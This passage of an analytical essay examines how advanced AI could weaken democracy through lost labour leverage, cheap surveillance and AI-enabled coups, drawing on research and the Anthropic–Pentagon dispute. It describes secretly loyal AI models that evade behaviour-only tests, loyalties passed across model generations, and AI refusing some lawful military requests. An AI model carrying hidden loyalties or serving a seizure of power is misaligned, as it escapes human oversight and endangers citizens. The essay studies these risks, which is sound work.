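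In a reply, Andersen and Ross argued that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil income that foreign companies had previously kept. An average over two centuries could easily hide such a change. If they are right, AI profits would free a government from relying on taxpayers only if it could collect those profits. If a few companies kept them, the government might instead come to depend on those companies, and Carvalho expects them to demand a say in its spending.

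Even researchers who conclude that oil harms democracy mostly find that it keeps autocracies from becoming democratic. For most countries close to building AGI, the more important question is whether oil destroys existing democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not.

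Norway is the best-known example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and the country remains one of the world's most democratic. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, warns other countries against expecting the same result. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a competent bureaucracy with little corruption, courts that worked well and a press that scrutinized the government.

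Norway's experience with oil is a good reason to expect strong institutions to survive a new source of wealth, but the Norwegian state has always needed its people. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, so most of its money comes from other sources, and Norwegians staff its hospitals, offices and army. AGI could end a state's dependence on its citizens for both revenue and work.

Oil has also produced very different results among autocracies. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand live births, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to rulers' fear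 of revolt. That explanation is much closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory than to one about the value of labour, since Oman's people got clinics without gaining the power to remove the sultan. Drago and Laine doubt that even this protection would last, because a ruler who gave way under threat could return to repression, and AI might let the state spot and defeat any revolt.

### Soldiers and the vote

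Rulers have also needed people to fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that states became more responsive partly because they relied on citizens for military service as well as work and taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* takes an older example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and as infantries replaced the charioteers, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

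The timing of democratic reforms in modern Europe suggests that military service may have helped men win the vote. The French regime fell after its defeat by Prussia in 1870, and a republic with votes for all men followed. Germany became a democracy after its armies collapsed in 1918. However, Acemoglu and Robinson explain both cases by the threat of revolution, and it is hard to tell whether governments were rewarding soldiers for their service or feared men who had learned to use guns. Sweden stayed out of the First World War and still conceded full democracy in 1918, after labour protests at home and revolution abroad had alarmed its conservatives.

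Other cases fit the military explanation badly. Prussia conscripted men throughout the nineteenth century but kept a voting system that heavily favoured the rich. Most democracies gave women the vote without ever conscripting them.

The end of conscription is a more direct test of what might happen under AGI. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote. People evidently don't lose their rights at once when they lose one form of leverage, at least while they have other forms. But both governments still needed volunteers, workers and taxpayers, so neither faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

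### How much governments still need workers

By available measures, rich countries are still far from that situation. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American income at about 60% and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century, but Carvalho cites research finding that it has fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. The decline may matter for inequality, but workers still receive more than half of what the economy produces. Governments also rely heavily on workers for revenue. Dorrell reports that employment taxes supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024, and 46% in Britain.

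The clearest sign of AI's effect on jobs is among young workers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Acemoglu regards as "the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI" (Fortune, 2026), tracks employment with Chandar and Chen using records from ADP, a payroll company. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

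This involves only a small share of the workforce. If people of that age were a tenth of all workers, and a third of them were in highly exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall would be roughly 0.6% of total employment. That is too small for any government to risk a general strike. The finding is still worrying, because the people missing from junior jobs this year won't be experienced workers in ten years.

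AI could also displace workers from more kinds of jobs than earlier machines did. Economists have often sorted jobs by how routine they are, because computers replaced routine work first and people could move into other kinds. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that AI affects routine and non-routine mental work alike, which would leave displaced office workers with fewer jobs to move into. But a job's exposure to AI means only that AI can do some of its tasks. The employer may use AI to replace the worker or to make the worker more productive.

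Economists disagree about how AI would affect wages and jobs if it kept improving. Dorrell describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines can eventually do every task that people can. Wages can collapse earlier if automation outpaces investment in new equipment and buildings, because there is then too little capital for the number of workers. Acemoglu has been more sceptical about AI's reach. In a 2023 book with Simon Johnson, which Carvalho quotes, he expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to cause mass joblessness. Carvalho replies that AI may go further than they assumed.

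Inequality could rise long before wages collapsed. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, economists at the International Monetary Fund, modelled the effect of AI on British households. The highest earners got the smallest share of their income from wages and owned the most wealth, so they stood to gain most if AI raised the returns on capital. Their jobs were also more likely to benefit from AI than to disappear. Rising inequality wouldn't meet the structural argument's condition, since the state would still depend on everyone else's work. But it would give the rich more to spend on politics while other people's bargaining power weakened.

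### Whether votes and courts can hold on their own

Many people would object that citizens of a democracy don't have to earn their rights by being useful. Most pensioners, for example, no longer work or fight, and they cost the state a great deal, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Acemoglu and Robinson otherwise explain the extension of the vote by rulers' fear of revolution, but they say British women gained it mostly because values changed. Courts also enforce the rights of people who contribute nothing to the economy.

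Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions are slow to change, but they expect incentives to prevail in the long run. They rely on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming societies almost everywhere became hierarchical and that industrial societies became freer because they needed educated workers and efficient markets. His evidence covers very long periods, so it doesn't rule out democracies lasting for several generations after the economic reasons for them have gone. That would be enough time to find new ways to protect them.

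Pensioners are also a small enough group for the rest of society to support, and workers defend pensions because they expect to draw them. If almost nobody worked, there would be no larger group of workers to support those who didn't. A vote has force only if officials count it honestly and the loser's own staff refuse to keep him in office, and a court ruling needs someone to carry it out. Institutions can survive when citizens have no economic value, but they need people who will act when a ruler ignores them. If machines replaced those people, votes and courts would lose the support that now protects pensioners despite their lack of economic value.

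The structural argument also has a weakness that its defenders rarely discuss, which is that most of the world's autocrats need their people's work as much as any democratic leader does. The Chinese government depends on hundreds of millions of workers but doesn't let them choose their leaders. In the United States, V-Dem recorded a weakening of legislative checks for 2025, when the state still relied on workers for most of its revenue. People gain bargaining power when rulers need them, but they have to organise to use it, and they may use it to get higher wages or better clinics instead of a say in government.

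The loss of leverage is therefore less likely to end democracy by itself than Drago and Laine suggest, and more likely to help other attacks on it succeed. A president who wanted to ignore a court, for example, would have less to fear from a general strike. Citizens also have reason to act while governments still need them. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the nineteenth-century poor did well to insist on the vote instead of accepting payments, because the threat behind their bargaining power was temporary and the payments would have ended with it. Workers who expect AGI to replace them are in a similar position. A one-off payment or a promise of future income would be worth much less to them than lasting power to enforce such a promise.

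## Cheap surveillance and the balance between state and society

To use their leverage over a government, citizens have to find one another, agree on a plan and act together. A state that could read every message and recognise every face could stop most of them while they were still planning. No state has ever employed enough people to do that much monitoring, but AGI might be able to do it in their place.

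A state can also be too weak to protect anyone's freedom. Bullock and colleagues therefore use a framework from Acemoglu and Robinson's later work to examine how AGI could make the state either too strong or too weak relative to society.

### The narrow corridor

The "narrow corridor" comes from a 2019 book of that name by Acemoglu and Robinson, who call the state "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes. The corridor lies between a despotic Leviathan that overpowers society and an absent Leviathan that can't keep order or protect rights. A country stays in the corridor only while state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

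The state can be large and still stay in the corridor. Citizens demand schools, safe food and pensions, so the state grows, and they form parties, unions and newspapers to control it. The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to extend their power, and because a new technology can strengthen one side before the other adjusts. Bullock and colleagues cite research by van Noort suggesting that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democratic governments adapted with social security and formal collective bargaining.

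The framework describes such changes better than it predicts them. Nobody has a scale for measuring the power of state and society, so a government can't use the framework to decide how many cameras are too many. But it does draw attention to whether AGI strengthens the state or its citizens first.

### What the Stasi needed people for

East Germany is the standard example of a state that tried to watch everyone. By 1988 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Archive. In a country of about 16.5 million people, that was one full-time employee for every 180 inhabitants, or one for every 59 if collaborators are included.

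Many of these people guarded politicians, checked passports or spied abroad rather than watching the public. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, the branch that dealt with political opposition had almost 1,500 full-time staff in October 1989. More than 200 of the 461 employees at its headquarters ran informants.

Surveillance took human work at every step, from opening letters and listening to telephone calls to writing summaries. The Stasi Records Archive reports in *about the archives* that 111 kilometres of documents survive, including about 12 kilometres of file cards from some 5,700 separate indexes. Connecting two facts about one person could mean searching several of those indexes by hand.

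The Stasi also needed loyal staff. The historian Jens Gieseke writes in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the handbook of the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, that the ministry applied its strict political standards to every employee, from kitchen help to minister, partly because it feared enemy agents. Each recruit was another person who might leak a file or warn a friend. AI systems would have no friends to warn, though someone could still hack them.

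Surveillance in East Germany depended on human labour, but that did not keep people free. Officers assigned informants to particular places and groups, but covered so many of these that the result came close to blanket surveillance, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. This surveillance did not save the regime. The minister in charge of the Stasi lost his post on 7 November 1989, two days before the Berlin Wall opened. By then hundreds of thousands of people were marching and the leaders would not order troops to shoot, so a list of the marchers' names was of little use to them.

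### The price of reading everything

AI models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a government has a model read 20,000 tokens of each person's communications a day, or roughly 15,000 English words. That is 7.3 million tokens per person a year. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading one person's communications would cost $0.73 a year, and reading those of 80 million people would cost about $58 million.

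Prices differ greatly between models, and one that understands irony and code words may cost far more than one that only sorts messages by topic. At $1 per million tokens the annual bill would be $584 million, and at $10 it would be $5.8 billion. A country of 80 million with the Stasi's ratio of full-time staff to population would need about 440,000 employees, who would cost $22 billion a year at $50,000 each. Even at a hundred times the assumed price, having a model read everything would be much cheaper than employing that staff.

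The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because Stasi officers also searched homes and made arrests. The token price leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages, transcribing speech, analysing video, storing the results and paying people to act on them. It also covers only a single reading, whereas an investigator would want the model to compare today's message with last year's and write a report. Encryption may be a bigger obstacle than any of these costs, since a model is useless for reading messages if the government cannot get the text. But a government could order companies to hand messages over, and many states already own large camera networks.

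Lower costs would also change how states enforce ordinary laws. Bullock and colleagues expect "perfect enforcement", in which governments monitor more of life and punish minor offences they now overlook. Their example is the American road safety regulator's 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police rarely punish people for this, though it is illegal. When software did it, the regulator could see every instance and insisted on full compliance.

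Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in strict enforcement, which would expose bad laws and might push legislatures to repeal them. That benefit depends on people being free to campaign for repeal. Where homosexuality was a crime, many campaigners for legalisation were breaking the law in private, and perfect enforcement would have put them in prison before they could persuade anyone.

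### Why false alarms stop a court but not a dictator

Suppose that 8,000 of the 80 million people are planning something the government wants to stop, and that an AI system is 99% accurate, meaning it flags 99% of the real targets and clears 99% of everyone else. It will find 7,920 of the 8,000. It will also flag about 800,000 of the other 79,992,000 people, so only about one in a hundred flagged people will be a real target.

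A judge who demands evidence against a particular person could not approve a search on those odds, let alone a conviction. The police would have to investigate further, which takes more labour. At ten hours a case, checking everyone on the list would occupy about 4,000 officers for a year. A second AI system with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms to about 8,000 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But two systems that process the same messages would probably misclassify many of the same jokes, so more than 8,000 false alarms would remain.

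A repressive government doesn't need to check whether the people its surveillance flags are really opponents. It can refuse 800,000 people a passport or a promotion without telling them why. False alarms hardly weaken the deterrent, because joining the opposition still raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%, which gives her a strong reason to stay at home. Punishing innocent people angers them and their families, but frightened people may keep their anger to themselves.

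Such a government can also make its system look more accurate by broadening its definition of an enemy. If it counts everyone who privately complains about it, it may have 8 million targets instead of 8,000. The same system would then be right about 92% of the people it flagged.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps a government suppress protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts in which police and other security bodies bought services from facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

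Beraja and colleagues tracked Chinese prefectures (the level of government below a province) over time and found that police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A local boom or slump might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so they also used the weather, which affects whether people gather but gives police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. When they counted only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

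It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings protesters out and found that it had less effect in prefectures where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of such weather by a quarter. AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference.

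AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the explanation that well-run cities simply buy more technology and have fewer protests. Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks. Facial recognition was apparently already replacing some surveillance labour.

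The purchases also helped the industry. When a company's first security contract followed unrest, the company produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Local repression in China may therefore have helped develop products that other governments can buy.

The result on later protest is less certain than the result on purchases. Although the weather was random, the amount of AI each police force owned was not, and a force that bought AI may have tightened control in other ways the data don't record. In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect of AI alone is statistically significant only at the 10% level. News reports from a censored country will miss some unrest, although counts from Radio Free Asia were very similar. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability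 mainly to AI. Their study also can't show what the same purchases would do in a country where protesters can sue the police and newspapers can report it.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In a democracy, an AI company may refuse to let the government use its AI for surveillance. Anthropic did this with the US Department of Defense, and the resulting dispute is the clearest test so far of how effective such a refusal is.

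Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the talks failed and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label more often given to foreign adversaries. After the department made the label official in early March 2026, its contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in their military work.

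The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the department had broken this law and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The other law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, whatever their motives, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains from a conservative point of view.

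On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this broader law, according to ABC News's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The vote was 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that they were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its announced limits is not the kind of risk the law describes. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review. Lin's decision remained in effect,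 and the appeals ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

Neither court had to decide whether mass surveillance with AI is lawful. If the government may insist on "all lawful uses", Americans' privacy depends on what the law forbids, and much of that law dates from a time when nobody could read everything. A supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for legal limits, because the government can buy from a competitor, which may be less willing to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

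The department's argument also has some merit. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a commander can't plan an operation around software that might refuse a task. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments and intercepted material. People who welcome a company's refusal to help with surveillance might object if a company refused to help an elected government collect taxes.

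### Private actors the state cannot control

Bullock and colleagues also describe how AGI could produce an absent Leviathan. Private groups that adopt it faster than government agencies can use it to build financial structures, communication channels and false identities that officials cannot penetrate. AI agents acting for millions of users could also generate more activity than any regulator can follow. A state that can't see what people earn or own will struggle to tax them, and if it can't enforce contracts or stop fraud, people have a reason to look for private protection.

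Suppose a tax evader's AI system registers 10,000 companies that own one another in circles. An auditor who needs two days to trace each company would take about 90 years to trace them all. An agency with its own AGI might do it in an afternoon, so the outcome depends on which side has the better system. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". They borrow "legibility" from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it for how far a state can see and measure the society it governs. The shift to electronic payments made economic life more legible and helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, but cryptocurrencies then gave money launderers a new way to hide.

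Bullock and colleagues rely mostly on analogies like this, and their evidence for a collapse of state authority is much thinner than the evidence from China for stronger control. AI agents did break into organisations' computer systems in 2026, but making a country ungovernable would take far more than that. States also have powers that software cannot copy. They can require a licence to register a company, freeze a bank account or seize a building, and a tax evader who wants to spend his money in the physical world will need a company, a bank account or a building.

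AGI could also push a country out of the corridor on both sides at once. A state might read ordinary people's messages while failing to tax a company whose AI systems are better than the state's. People would then be under the despotic Leviathan's surveillance without the protection from powerful private interests that a strong state is supposed to provide.

### What a capable state protects

Weak government is dangerous for people who can't pay for their own security. In 1957, when a mob and the governor of Arkansas kept nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, federal soldiers escorted them in. The students had a constitutional right to attend, but they needed a federal government strong enough to enforce it against local opposition. Labour and pollution rules also depend on inspectors who can find out what employers and factories are doing.

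AGI could make this protection cheaper, and fairer if tax inspectors could audit the rich as easily as they now audit low-paid workers. Bullock and colleagues also suggest that some of the conflict with privacy is avoidable. Analysts can already compute some results from encrypted data without seeing the records, and other methods let people prove one fact, such as their age, without revealing the rest of a document. A government that refused to use AI at all would leave its citizens exposed to fraudsters and companies that did use it.

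The danger of state surveillance depends less on how much information the state holds than on whom it is about, who may search it, and whether citizens can find out what officials did with it. Journalists, auditors and opposition parties can use AI too, for example to read a ministry's contracts faster than any newsroom could before. But they can read only what the ministry releases, while the ministry can compel other people to hand over their records. Without new rights to information, AI would help the state watch its citizens more than it would help them watch the state.

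Even a government that respects such rights has to consider how its successors could use the systems it builds. An honest tax office could try to catch fraud by building a system that links everyone's payments, travel and contacts. The next government would inherit it and could use it to monitor the opposition by changing a few instructions, whereas the Stasi took decades to recruit its staff.

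## Seizure of power by a small group

A leader who used such a surveillance system against the opposition would still need people to make arrests, guard the parliament and run the broadcasters, and any of them might refuse. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems would do this work instead. There is no known attempt at such a coup, so the evidence comes from how past coups worked and how close current AI is to replacing the people they depended on.

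### Why coups need cooperation

Officers who stage a military coup use troops to remove a government, usually within hours or days. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power, often over years. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, gives Venezuela as the clearest complete example of an executive coup. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

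In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He concluded that a military coup is a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a violent election won by the more popular side. Few officers want to fight their own army, and supporting the losing side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore try to convince officers that most of the army has already joined the coup, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

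Suppose an officer dislikes the plotters of a coup. He would lose 100 by ending up on the losing side and gain 10 by acting on his principles. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, his expected loss is 100(1 − p) if he joins and 100p − 10 if he opposes it, so he does better to join once p exceeds 0.55. If every officer reasons like this, a determined minority can carry out a coup that most of the army opposes, because those who oppose it don't know they are the majority.

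The same uncertainty can defeat a leader whose subordinates hesitate. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and accused the opposition of anti-state activities. Soldiers entered the National Assembly but didn't prevent its members from meeting. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the members dragged out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon backed down before dawn. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office the following April, said that citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police had made the quick vote possible. The soldiers' slowness was enough, without a mutiny, to give the members time to vote, and an automated force might have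 acted faster.

Refusal can also come later and from civilians. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where soldiers took power but eventually gave it up because so much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. But nobody can count on refusal. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts how Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973 and ended 46 years of democratic rule, only six months after his coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections.

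The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports that military coups have become much rarer, and that Singh found them most likely in countries that had already had one. Citizens of stable democracies therefore have good reason to feel safe from their soldiers, though this safety depends partly on each soldier expecting the others to refuse to join a coup.

### Three ways to do without accomplices

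Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of the argument. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, public administration and hacking, and that can do physical work through robots. This is a much higher standard than AGI, and the report acknowledges that present systems fall far short of it. "Loyal" here describes only behaviour, and an AI system is loyal to someone if it serves that person ahead of the law or its official users.

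The people who set an AI workforce's rules would decide whom it obeyed, and they could make it openly loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a government to buy robots in place of soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders, although nobody designed them for a coup. A ruler who took power this way could later replace even his closest allies, who would otherwise be best placed to remove him.

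Hidden loyalties in AI systems would matter most where people would resist openly loyal systems. The chief executive of an AI company has no authority over the army, but the company's models may help to design and run the army's systems. If he could secretly make those models loyal to him, and the company used them to develop their successors, the loyalty might pass from one generation to the next until it reached the armed forces. An army that tested only the finished product might not detect the loyalty.

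A few people might also gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. They could use it to plan political strategy, to hack into and control automated weapons, or to build up an armed force in factories with no human workers to report it. Forethought expects access to narrow as training costs rise, as governments merge projects for security reasons, and as companies that automate their research need fewer human researchers. It isn't clear how good AI will become at politics. Davidson expects AI to become good at politics later than at programming or mathematics, because a computer can automatically check a proof but not a plan for splitting a governing coalition.

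Forethought identifies three kinds of people who are best placed to attempt such a coup. Each already has part of what it would require.

| Actor | Existing advantage | Main routes to power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Formal command of the army and civil service | Insist openly that government AI put presidential orders first, or use superior AI to outmanoeuvre opponents | Courts, legislators and the public can see what is happening |
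| Military officials | Command of units and access to restricted systems | Order automated forces to act, or use AI to convince other officers that a coup has already won | Other commanders control their own forces |
| Leader of an AI project | First access to the most capable models | Hide loyalties in systems that the state adopts, or turn a large automated industry to making weapons | No legal authority, and discovery would end the attempt |

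Davidson thinks seizing power would be technically much harder for a company than for a president, who can claim a legitimate reason for each step. A company that hid a loyalty in its models would risk someone discovering it years later with a better test. Its general-purpose model probably wouldn't control weapons directly either. An army would have hundreds of specialised systems, and its contractors would inspect many of the designs.

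As far as Davidson knows, no arms manufacturer has ever used its products to take over its own country. Manufacturers need the army's soldiers to operate the weapons, and no single company makes all the weapons. An AI company would face neither limit if it had no serious competitor and its systems both designed and operated the weapons.

### Emergencies and obedient officials

A leader is more likely to get the powers he wants during an emergency. Lazar and Cuéllar describe three ways AI agents could help create one. Private groups could use them to develop weapons, a state could lose control of agents it had built as weapons, or an arms race could become a reason to restrict political and economic freedom. Few South Koreans believed Yoon's claim of an emergency, but a real attack with AI would be much more convincing, and a leader could exploit it without having caused it. Forethought adds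 that war, a pandemic or a natural disaster could also lead a government to install AI systems in a hurry, with little scrutiny of whom they obeyed.

Lazar and Cuéllar also worry about a perfectly obedient bureaucracy. A president now relies on people to carry out orders, and they can use their own judgement to slow those orders down. If AI agents ran much of the administration or the army, a leader could wear the state "like an exoskeleton". Developers could give the agents grounds for refusing orders, but agents don't refuse by default, and building ones that do would bring its own risks. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest that the move to AI agents might begin with AI managers making public employees so miserable that they welcome automation.

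An obedient bureaucracy would be particularly useful for autocratic legalism, a term from research on Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela. An elected leader keeps courts and legislatures but makes them approve whatever the leader wants, and attacks independent bodies such as newspapers, universities and law firms. Each step is formally legal, which makes it hard to say when democracy has ended. But people have to carry out each step, and some of them will object.

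Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. Suppose a minister wants to punish a newspaper through the tax system. Today he must ask an official to open an audit, and the official may guess the reason and refuse or tell a journalist. If AI audited every company, it would probably find errors at most of them, including the newspaper. The minister could then pursue the newspaper's errors and ignore the rest, without giving a plainly improper order.

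U.S. law might not forbid even an army of robots that obeyed only the president. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, and Davidson thinks such an army would clearly violate its spirit. But the framers didn't anticipate one, and he isn't confident that a court would find it illegal. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar says that extreme concentration of power might not require a coup. A small group with much better AI might get around checks and balances that evolved to work at human speed.

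Democracies can backslide without AI, as the United States did in 2025. But AI could remove the resistance leaders still meet, so it would be most dangerous where backsliding had already begun. Davidson thinks autocracies such as China and Russia face the greatest risk, because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps.

### How large a lead a coup would need

The full scenario depends on four conditions: a large lead in AI, AI that reliably obeys the people seizing power, a force or administration that can run without human staff, and rivals who fail to react in time. Different routes to power need different combinations of these.

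A company would probably need a lead in AI more than other groups would, because otherwise the government or a competitor could use equally good AI against it. There was little sign of such a lead in 2025 or 2026. According to Forethought, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each led at some point by April 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Lazar and Cuéllar judged later that year that many companies could train frontier models, although they warned that larger firms were already buying smaller ones. The nearly simultaneous flagship releases of November 2026 also suggest a close race.

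Those comparisons are reassuring only about models available outside the companies. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. If progress accelerated, outsiders might still think the race was close when one company had already won.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow even if every company followed the same path. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every six months, the leader will always be twice as capable. But if the first doubling takes six months and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, the leader will be nearly three times as capable after nine months and nearly five times as capable after ten and a half. Progress couldn't accelerate like that for long, and shortages of chips or electricity might prevent the acceleration from starting. Still, a close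 race today is weak evidence that the race would stay close once AI does most of the research.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) argues that competition between AI companies helps expose hidden loyalties. Someone who had tampered with one company's models would probably not have managed to tamper with all the others, so a government could have models from several companies check one another's work. These checks would fail if one company pulled far ahead, which the essay considers more likely than not.

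A president might not need better AI than everyone else to stage a coup, because ten equally capable companies could all sell him obedient robots. Competition between AI companies therefore protects a country much better against a coup by one of them than against a coup by the government that buys their products.

### Whether the AI would obey

Present AI systems would be unreliable helpers in a seizure of power. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's newest model often misjudges what its user wanted, and Claude refused some of the American military's requests. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, simple hidden loyalties in openly available models can already go undetected by tests that examine only a model's behaviour.

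Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that a chief executive who could train a model to hide its aims should fear that it was also hiding some from him. If he were only 95% sure of its loyalty, a coup would carry a 5% risk of handing power to the model. Filan thought that people who already led comfortable lives would not take that risk.

Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outsiders had, and that companies might release their models despite a similar risk. He conceded that someone planning a coup would want to spread the AI faster than was otherwise prudent, so fear of losing control of it might restrain them somewhat. That fear would restrain cautious people, but about half of the coup attempts Singh studied failed, and the people behind them could expect prison or death if they lost. Anyone willing to accept those odds is unlikely to worry much about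 a one-in-twenty risk of losing control of the AI.

The leader might also wrongly believe that he controls the AI. Forethought argues that someone could carry out a coup with systems that only appeared to obey, and then lose power to them. The leader's loss of power wouldn't restore the democracy he had overthrown.

### Who controls physical force

Humans still control the use of physical force, which is the best reason to think that no such coup is close. Forethought notes that military AI systems in 2025 only followed instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping their use legal. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) found that AI did not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten the survival of American society, and reported no known AI breakthrough that could undermine the country's military superiority. Civilian government is not much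 closer to running without people, since most of its AI systems still only advise officials.

Governments may go further, however. The US Department of Defense rejected Anthropic's condition that Claude not be used in fully autonomous weapons, and military competition will give other governments reasons to automate too. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies Forethought's argument to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because a few people with exceptional hacking ability would be much more dangerous once armies depended on autonomous weapons.

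Forethought also argues that plotters would not need a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Davidson suggests that 10% of military AI systems being secretly loyal to the plotters might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. That works if the other 90% are machines designed to stop when the law is unclear, but it is less convincing if they are people. The officers Singh describes stay passive partly because they don't want to kill their comrades, and they would probably have fewer qualms about destroying robots. Soldiers in a partly automated army could therefore resist a coup by machines more fiercely than a coup by humans, at least while they had weapons that worked without the plotters' AI.

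### Whether anyone would stop it in time

Even a large concentration of power doesn't guarantee a successful coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Many such ways still exist because power remains widely spread. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

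Davidson argues that opponents could not rely on their own AI to stop a coup, because the government decides which software runs on its robots and in its agencies. An opposition party's AI might produce excellent advice, but it would have no legal authority to give orders. The opposition would need the plan to leak early or people inside the government who could still interrupt it.

Anthropic recently resisted a government by refusing to drop its limits on military use. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. The company could challenge the government in court, which is how checks on power should work, but the first ruling took about five months. Courts this slow can deal with backsliding if officials obey them, but they can do little about a seizure of power that is over in a night, when the outcome depends on whoever is at the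 parliament or in the barracks.

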